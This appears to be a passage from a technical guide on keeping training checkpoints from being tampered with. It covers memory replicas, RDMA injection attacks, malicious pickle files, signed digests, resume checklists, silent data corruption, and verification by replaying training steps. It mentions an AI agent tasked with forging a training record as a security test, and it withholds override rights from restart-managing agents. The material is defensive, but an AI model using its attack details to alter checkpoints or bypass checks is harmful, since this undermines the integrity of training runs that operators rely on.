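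A resuming job looks for a checkpoint in the cluster's memory first, then in S3. If neither has one, the sample code in AWS's *Tiered checkpointing* starts again from step 0. A long run should stop with an error instead, since missing checkpoints could be a sign of sabotage.

The library uses pickle to read checkpoint data from S3, and AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* warns that this extends the trust boundary. The job then has to trust everyone who can write to the bucket, unless it checks digests before loading.

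The background program can also serve other software. LMCache's *SageMaker Hyperpod* explains how to connect LMCache, a tool that stores intermediate results for language models, to the same program. By default, LMCache connects over unencrypted HTTP and uses a shared-memory area that belongs to the host machine. The checkpoint library may use different settings, so an operator should find out which containers can reach the program and the shared memory. Each job's checkpoints have a namespace, but a namespace alone does not restrict access, so it is worth testing whether another job can overwrite them.

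Amazon also advertises "consistency guarantees" for the library. In checkpointing, consistency often means only that all the shards come from the same step. An operator could test whether the library detects altered data by changing one byte of a copy in a test cluster and then forcing a recovery.

Other products differ mainly in where they keep the copies. Google's multi-tier checkpointing saves checkpoints to each machine's local storage, often a disk simulated in memory, then copies them to other machines and backs them up to Google's object store. NVIDIA's Resiliency Extension can also save checkpoints locally and copy them to other machines. With torchft, a PyTorch library for fault tolerance, a recovering group of machines gets its state directly from a healthy group. AWS now offers a similar feature called "checkpointless training", in which healthy machines supply the state and the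 job doesn't have to restart.

Live transfers like these leave no stored file to examine afterwards, so the receiving machine has to check the data as it arrives against a digest for that exact step.

### Where false data can enter a recovery

Suppose machine 57 in the example run breaks down, and its partner, machine 58, holds the only other current copy of machine 57's eight shards. The table shows how recovery would proceed with Gemini's design.

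| Stage | Who could supply false data | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator tells the replacement where to get its state | Whoever controls the coordinator or can write to the database it relies on | The newest record from the signing service |
| Machine 58 reads the copy from its memory | Its training process, its administrators, or another process that can write to the buffer | A digest from machine 57, stored elsewhere |
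| The copy crosses the network | A machine posing as machine 58, or a device along the route | The same digest, or an authenticated connection |
| The replacement opens the copy | Anyone who could alter it earlier, by adding a malicious pickle | Sending plain arrays instead of a pickle |
| The other 127 machines reload their own copies | Software or administrators on each machine | Digests stored elsewhere |

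Gemini's coordinator runs on one of the ordinary training machines, and if that machine fails, another takes over. An attacker who controls the coordinator could direct a replacement machine to the wrong source for its checkpoint. They could also report a healthy machine as broken to trigger a recovery at a time that suits them.

Someone who can alter a machine's local copy of a checkpoint and then crash its training process will make the run load the altered state, without sending anything over the network.

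Gemini's copies are hard to open safely because Gemini turns them into PyTorch files only after a failure, so nobody can know a file's digest in advance. The replacement machine could check the digests of the tensors inside, but only after opening the file, when malicious code may already have run. Sending the raw arrays would avoid this, since the signed manifest can list their names, shapes and number formats. It could also save most of the 162 seconds that Gemini spends creating files.

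### Remote direct memory access

Training clusters often move data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the other machine's processor. With a variant called GPUDirect RDMA, the card can access GPU memory directly, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains. The two common kinds of RDMA network are InfiniBand, which has its own cables and switches, and RoCE, which runs over Ethernet.

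Before a machine accepts such requests, its software registers a region of memory and receives a 32-bit access key for it. A remote machine has to include the key and a memory address in its request, but nothing in the request packet proves who sent it. According to *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), the receiving card checks the packet's checksums, connection number and sequence number, then whether the key permits the access.

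*An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) points out that anyone with a valid key and address can read or write the memory without further authentication. The processor isn't involved, so ordinary software can't log the access. An attacker could change a replica long before a failure and leave no record on the machine holding it.

Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) showed in *ReDMArk* that attackers in the network or on connected machines could get past the protections in InfiniBand-based networks, injecting packets and accessing memory without permission. Taranov and Rothenberger published a list of ten vulnerabilities with the code, including poorly randomised access keys, connection numbers that count upwards, and a lack of encryption and authentication. An attacker should need billions of guesses to find a 32-bit key, but may need very few if the key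 is predictable.

NeVerMore showed that a user without administrator rights could inject packets into the RDMA connection of another program using the same network card. The cards let any user open a second connection to the same destination, and the packets don't identify the local connection they came from. The demonstrated attack manipulated data on remote disks, not checkpoints, but according to the paper any system using RDMA is exposed. On a machine that runs several users' jobs, an ordinary user might therefore be able to alter another user's replica in transit.

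### Isolating and authenticating the network

If each run has its own machines, no other user shares its network card. If users must share a card, it can appear as several virtual cards, one for each user. NeVerMore assumes for its local attacks that nobody has set this up. Switches can also keep different customers' traffic apart, and *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes how to do this on Slingshot, a supercomputer network, when Kubernetes manages the jobs. Separation reduces flexibility more than speed, because the cluster can no longer put any job on any free machine.

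Replicas also don't need to be open to the network all the time. In Gemini's design, checkpoint pieces arrive in a small GPU buffer and the partner machine moves them to host memory, so the large host buffers never need an access key. A system that writes directly to host memory could revoke the key once a copy is complete. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* suggests keys that expire quickly and cover only a small region.

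RDMA has no built-in encryption (*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, 2026), but some network cards can add it. IPsec, a standard way to encrypt and authenticate network traffic, works with RoCE but not with native InfiniBand (Taranov, *SRDMA*, 2021). IPsec adds 32 bytes to each packet, which is 0.8 percent of a 4,096-byte payload. Taranov's design, sRDMA, adds 16 bytes and uses separate keys for each connection, but its prototype needed programmable network cards. Google's PSP also encrypts on the card, without using the processor (*The Computer System Trail*, 2026).

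IPsec stops an attacker on another machine from posing as the partner. It doesn't stop the local user described in NeVerMore, because the network card encrypts and authenticates that user's packets like any others. It also doesn't help if the partner is compromised, because the false data then come from the right machine over a secure connection.

### Digests held by a third party

A digest of the replica can catch all of these changes, but not if the partner keeps the digest. If only the original machine holds the digest, it is lost if that machine fails. Each machine should therefore send its digests to the signing service at every save, as it does for checkpoints in storage.

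A machine can hash its own copy in host memory while the network sends the other copy. Steps in Gemini's largest test took 62 seconds. If the example run had similar steps and made a copy at each one, hashing would use about 5 percent of one processor core per writer. The signing service would receive 32 KiB of digests per step and sign about 1,400 records a day.

The replacement machine should receive the whole copy into memory that nobody else can write to, hash it there and load it from the same place. If the buffer remains open to RDMA, someone could change the data between the check and the load.

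Memory copies need a separate series of records from checkpoints in storage, because a power cut can erase every memory copy. If they shared a series, the newest record could point to a checkpoint that no longer exists. With separate series, the job can try the checkpoint in the newest memory record and, if it is gone, load the one in the newest storage record. An attacker who destroys the memory copies can therefore set the run back no further than the last save to storage.

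Digests still miss anything that went wrong before the hashing, a problem that the certified in-memory checkpoints in the next section address.

### Comparing two replicas

While both partners are running, they can check their copies of the same shard without a signing service by hashing them and exchanging the results. A difference shows that one copy has changed, but not which. After a hardware failure, only one copy is left, so this check is no longer possible.

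With three copies, two would remain after a failure, and the replacement machine could compare them and stop loading if they differ. Gemini keeps two buffers for every copy, one for the last complete checkpoint and one for the checkpoint in progress, so in the example run a third copy would raise memory use on each machine from about 202 GB to 304 GB. Each machine would also have to send its state to two others instead of one, which would double the checkpoint traffic.

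Comparing copies can still miss tampering, because two compromised machines could return the same false data. A digest in the signing service takes up 32 bytes per shard and lets the replacement machine check a single copy. Comparing copies is more useful as a regular test during training, because it can reveal a faulty memory chip or an intruder before the run needs the replica.

### The order of fallback

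With digests in place, a restarting job can follow Gemini's order and check each copy before using it:

1. Each machine hashes the copy in its own memory and compares it with the newest memory record.
2. A machine whose copy is missing or doesn't match fetches one from its partner and checks that.
3. If the run keeps further copies, the machine tries those.
4. If any shard still has no valid copy, all the machines load the newest signed checkpoint from storage and check it against its manifest.

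No machine should start training until every machine has reported a valid copy of the same step. Otherwise, 127 machines could continue from step 3,040 while a replacement machine loads step 3,000 from storage.

One bad shard can therefore send the whole run back to the last checkpoint in storage, and the amount of training lost depends on how often the run saves there. Gemini's tests saved to storage every three hours, which means losing an hour and a half of training on average. For 1,024 GPUs at $2 an hour each, that is about $3,100. Saving to storage every half hour would reduce the average loss to about $500.

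An attacker who controls a machine could cause this loss repeatedly by supplying copies that fail the check. If a partner machine's copy fails, the job should replace that machine before restarting, even if the cause looks like a memory fault.

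## Checking a checkpoint before the resume and acting on a failure

The resume is the last chance to keep an altered checkpoint out of the model. Digests taken at capture, a signed manifest and locked copies allow a thorough check, but only if the loader uses all of them in the right order. A checkpoint that passes can still be wrong, because faulty hardware or software may have corrupted the state before it was hashed.

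### The resume checklist

1. Ask the signing service which run, record number and step to expect. Whoever writes to the checkpoint storage must not be able to change the answer.
2. Verify the signature with a public key from outside that storage, and compare the signed fields with the job's own run, code and settings.
3. Fetch the exact versions listed in the manifest into memory or a directory that only the loader can write to.
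4. Stop if a shard is missing, has the wrong size or isn't in the manifest.
5. Hash the bytes that the job is about to load and compare the digests with the manifest.
6. Load the data in a way that can't run code from the files.
7. Compare the loaded state with the state at the save, including the optimizer state, counters, random-number state and data position.
8. Start training only when every process has passed for the same step.

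Extra files are a risk because some loaders search a directory and open whatever they find. An unlisted pickle file with random-number state could run code even if every listed shard is genuine.

An easy mistake in step 5 is to have a script hash a shard on the shared file system and then have the training job open the same path. This reads the shard twice, and an attacker can replace it between the two reads. Loading took 33 minutes on average on Lablup's cluster, so the gap can be long. As with a memory replica, the loader should read each shard once into private memory, then hash it and load it from there.

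### Comparing the loaded state with the saved state

Correct bytes can still produce a wrong state if the loading software skips or misplaces something. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to test training software before a long run. Its save-and-resume test records the state of every process right after a save, starts a new run from the checkpoint, and compares the two states bit for bit.

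Across three training frameworks and five models, Plumbline found 61 problems, 32 of which caused no error message. In five of those 32, the resumed state differed from the saved state. The affected parts were the learning-rate schedule, the data position, the optimizer's step count and a large table of learned values. The save-and-resume test found all five first.

In one of these cases, the optimizer of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, lost its step count when training resumed. The training loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7 percent, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02 percent. According to Wen and colleagues, NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge accepts a resumed run if its loss is within 1 percent of the uninterrupted run's. That tolerance is 50 times the largest difference they measured between uninterrupted runs, so a smaller fault of the same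 kind could pass.

Another of Plumbline's tests fills every weight with an invalid number before loading, so any weight the loader skips is easy to detect. The test takes little enough compute to run at every resume.

Plumbline runs before the real training starts. During the run, the tensor digests in the manifest can serve the same purpose if each process hashes its tensors after loading them and compares the results with the manifest. If the run resumes on a different number of GPUs, each process holds different pieces of the tensors, so the digests must cover whole tensors to remain comparable.

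### Why a valid digest can approve a wrong state

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the integrity of stored data from the correctness of the computation. A digest can confirm integrity, meaning that the data are what the training run produced. Confirming correctness, meaning that the run performed its steps properly, requires redoing some of those steps.

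Silent data corruption is the most common reason that a checkpoint with a valid digest holds a wrong state. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) says that it affected Google's Gemini models every one to two weeks and that Meta reported six incidents in a 54-day run. Error-correcting memory doesn't help when a chip gets a calculation wrong. Testing GPUs beforehand helps only partly. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of defective GPUs at ByteDance, found that the faults often appear as the hardware ages, and that a GPU can pass general stress tests yet fail on particular training data.

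Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training small language models on one GPU. Most of these faults left the loss close to normal, but every run ended with different weights from a fault-free run. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did the most harm. In some runs, the size of the gradient jumped from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. The team injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such harm would occur in practice.

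The best time to catch such a fault is before the optimizer applies the bad update. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that looks for faults at that point and repeats a suspicious step. It caught 71 percent of injected faults in one small model and 63 percent in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught just over 40 percent of faults that changed only ten values. Some corrupted states will therefore be saved in checkpoints with valid digests and signatures.

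### SCOUT and certified checkpoints

Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, presents a system that recomputes small parts of the training during the run and uses the results to decide which checkpoints are safe to load. It relies on the parallel copies of the model in a large run, which give several processes equivalent work. In Meta's 405-billion-parameter run, there were 128 such processes for each part of the model. A check works like this:

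1. Between two training steps, one process sends the others its input and random-number state for one layer.
2. All of them recompute the layer with settings that make the arithmetic reproducible.
3. Each process reduces its result to a 64-bit hash, and they exchange the hashes.
4. If more than half agree, SCOUT reports any process with a different hash as faulty.

If a model has N similar layers and SCOUT replays V variants of the input every I steps, it increases the training time by a fraction of about V/(I × N). For three variants, 20 steps and 50 layers, that is 0.3 percent. This is an estimate, since Wang didn't measure the added time in a full training run.

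For most models, one clean check is enough to certify the checkpoint captured after it. Mixture-of-experts models need more checks because they send each piece of text through only some of their parts. The amount of work per part keeps changing, and a fault may appear only at certain workload sizes. For these models, SCOUT rotates through a list of test cases. After each full round without errors, it stores the latest checkpoint as a candidate and promotes the previous candidate to "verified". One round isn't enough, because a fault could corrupt the state just after the test case that would catch it has run.

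The verified checkpoint is therefore between one and two rounds old, or 5 to 11 hours with 16 test cases, one check every 20 steps and a minute per step. SCOUT loads it only if it has confirmed data corruption or can't reach a machine. If a machine was merely slow, SCOUT loads the newest checkpoint in memory. After any other failure, it runs all the test cases first and loads the newest checkpoint only if they pass.

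In tests on 16 GPUs, SCOUT identified the faulty process for all 344 injected numerical errors, 64 of them nearly invisible, and raised no false alarm in 30 clean runs. It also excluded the corrupted checkpoints in the recovery tests and restored the previous state bit for bit. The errors came from software, though, and SCOUT can miss a fault that occurs only once.

SCOUT protects against broken hardware much better than against attackers. It can't detect an altered shard that every copy of the model has loaded, because the results from all the processes then match. A compromised process can also behave correctly during the checks and falsify its ordinary work. The "verified" label belongs in the signed record, because an attacker who can change the label can choose which checkpoint the run loads.

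### Replaying random steps

Liu and Sharma's system records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step. For each weight matrix W, it computes WQ, where Q is a fixed matrix with relatively few columns, and hashes the result. A change D to the weights leaves the fingerprint the same only if DQ = 0. If Q has l columns, a hidden edit must therefore change at least l + 1 weights in every row it alters.

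An edit between two steps causes a mismatch between the fingerprint taken after the first step and the one taken before the second. A false computation within a step is harder to catch because only the random replays can reveal it. Like SciCheck, the system chooses which steps to replay after recording the results. At a replay rate of 1 percent, the probability that k false steps all escape is at least 0.99ᵏ, so there must be at least 299 false steps for a 95 percent chance of catching the manipulation.

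The team tested the fingerprint by making random changes to selected parts of a 100-million-parameter model. The fingerprint missed some changes, but those barely affected the model's outputs and never changed its top predictions. However, the team measured the outputs on only six artificial inputs, which could miss a backdoor because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. In a harder test, they trained a model to change its behaviour on chosen text while trying to keep its fingerprint the same. The fingerprint exposed every resulting model they reported.

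For a stored checkpoint, an ordinary digest takes less computation and covers every bit. The replay is useful against a dishonest or faulty training process, but its overhead was up to 19 percent even in the multi-GPU tests that suited the system best. That would add about ten days to a 54-day run. The system also relies on a deliberately obscured program that runs on the trainer's own machine. An AI agent spent eight hours trying to forge a record and failed, but the team acknowledges that this was not a full security audit.

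### Statistics and spot-checks

*SciCheck* combines replay with a statistical test. The verifier first trains a model itself and records figures such as the size of the gradient at each step. It then looks for unusual patterns in the same figures from the submitted run and re-executes ten randomly chosen 50-step segments. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, so the results are only a rough guide to large language models.

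The full procedure caught every run in which an attacker had flipped the signs of some gradients or corrupted some training data. It wrongly rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs, depending on the type of model. In fabricated runs, the trainer skipped part of the work and copied plausible figures from earlier steps. The statistical tests could hardly tell these runs from honest ones, so only the replay was useful for detecting them. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k segments, the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is about 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

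| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass ten replays | Passed in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | 0% |

Someone who alters a checkpoint may need to tamper with only one segment, and SciCheck would have a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of replaying that segment. Verification also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because of the verifier's own run; the replays took less than 1.5 seconds.

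A defender worried about one particular checkpoint can replay the whole interval before it instead of drawing at random. With 1,024 GPUs and a save every half hour, this takes 512 GPU-hours, or about $1,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That is too much to spend on every save but reasonable for the final checkpoint.

### Reproducible arithmetic

All these replays depend on the computation giving the same result each time. GPUs often add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Liu and Sharma found that their training was reproducible bit for bit on the same hardware, but a different type of GPU may not give identical results.

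SciCheck measures the distance between the replayed and recorded weights at the end of a training segment, relative to how far the weights moved during that segment. For its image-recognition model, whose arithmetic varied most, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the recorded weights could be off by most of the distance they moved in the segment and still pass. One partly fabricated segment passed with an error of 0.58, below its limit of 0.65.

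When a run with reproducible arithmetic resumes after a failure, the steps it repeats can also serve as a replay check. Suppose it fails at step 3,040, loses its memory copies and resumes from step 3,000. It has to repeat those 40 steps anyway, and the signing service may already hold digests of the memory copies from the first attempt. If the new digests differ, something went wrong in one of the attempts or the checkpoint changed in between. If they match, the repeated steps were probably sound, but the comparison would miss an error already present at step 3,000.

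### Finding the cause of a failed check

Before anyone retries the resume, an engineer should stop the clean-up job and put a hold on the suspect files. Automatic restarts can destroy evidence by overwriting memory copies and deleting incomplete checkpoints.

If the digest doesn't match, the data changed after the software hashed it. If it matches but the state is wrong, the problem arose earlier, or the loader misread the file. The practitioner's note *silent data corruption* suggests testing the second case by going back to a checkpoint, recomputing and seeing whether the problem returns. When the test is repeated on different machines, an error that occurs only on one GPU points to hardware, while an error that occurs everywhere points to software, training data or a checkpoint that was already wrong.

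| Cause | Evidence | What to preserve | How far to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged upload | Wrong digest and usually a wrong CRC, damage in a few blocks, errors in the upload log | The damaged object and the logs | Not at all if another copy passes, otherwise one checkpoint |
| Silent data corruption | Valid digest, but one process or GPU gives different results in a replay | The GPU, unrepaired, with the batch and random-number state that triggered the fault | To a checkpoint from before the fault, supported by a replay |
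| Software fault | Valid digest, same error on healthy machines, often after an update | The container image, library versions and settings | Not at all if only the loader is faulty, otherwise to before the update |
| Tampering | Wrong digest with valid CRCs, an unexpected upload or login, a moved pointer, or an invalid signature | All versions, access logs, signed records and the affected machines | To before the first altered state that the run used |

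If a file's digest is wrong but its CRCs are valid, somebody or some program has probably rewritten the file, because random damage almost never leaves a CRC intact. The harmless explanation is that the run saved the same step twice, which the training log would show.

Silent data corruption and a compromised machine can look identical, since both produce a wrong state with a valid digest. Operators should copy the suspect machine's disks, reinstall its software, and run the same work on it again. If the error returns, the hardware is almost certainly faulty. If it doesn't, the cause may have been an intruder or a fault that rarely recurs, and it is safer to assume an intruder until operators find reason in the logs to think otherwise.

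### What going back costs

Llama 3's largest model trained on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, with a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). That makes about 466 resumes. The table assumes a run of this size, a save every half hour and a price of $2 per GPU-hour, and it excludes the work lost in any restart.

| Decision | Time lost | GPU-hours | Cost |
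|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a good copy of a damaged shard | 5 minutes | 1,365 | $2,700 |
| Go back one more checkpoint | 30 minutes | 8,192 | $16,400 |
| Go back to a verified checkpoint after silent data corruption | 8 hours | 131,072 | $262,000 |
| Go back to before yesterday's faulty update | 24 hours | 393,216 | $786,000 |
| Go back to before an attacker's first login a week ago | 7 days | 2.75 million | $5.5 million |

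The team can often avoid the last row, because an altered file in storage affects the model only if the run loads it. If the logs show that all of the roughly 60 resumes the run would have made that week passed the digest check, the attacker can't have changed the model by editing stored checkpoints, and the team doesn't have to discard the week's work. This holds only if the attacker never reached the training machines or the signing service. The loader should therefore send the result of every check to a log that the training job can't edit.

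### The pressure to skip the check

In this example, idle GPUs cost about $550 a minute, so someone will eventually suggest resuming first and investigating later. The check itself rarely causes much delay. Ten seconds at each of 466 resumes adds up to 78 minutes, or 0.1 percent of the run. Diagnosis takes much longer; Wang cites a production study in which finding a faulty machine by hand took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days.

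The cluster doesn't have to wait for the diagnosis. Going back one more checkpoint loses half an hour of training, so it is the better choice if resolving doubts about the newest checkpoint would take longer than that. The job can do this automatically if the older checkpoint passes the same checks, while engineers examine the preserved files. After two failures in a row, the job should stop and alert someone, because an attacker may be corrupting one checkpoint after another.

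False alarms also tempt people to switch checks off. At SciCheck's highest false-alarm rate, 4.4 percent, a run with 466 resumes would have about 20 false alarms. Digest and signature checks produce practically no false alarms on undamaged data, so they can block a resume automatically. A statistical warning should trigger a replay instead.

The team still needs an emergency override, for instance when the signing service is down. Plumbline never counts an incomplete comparison as passed, and a resume should treat an incomplete check the same way. Two people could then jointly approve an unverified resume, with a signed record of the reason. Neither the training job nor an AI agent that manages restarts should have that permission. Every later checkpoint should be marked "unverified" until someone completes the missing check. If that check fails, the team has to discard all of those checkpoints,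 so the cost of the override grows by $16,400 for every half hour the check is delayed.
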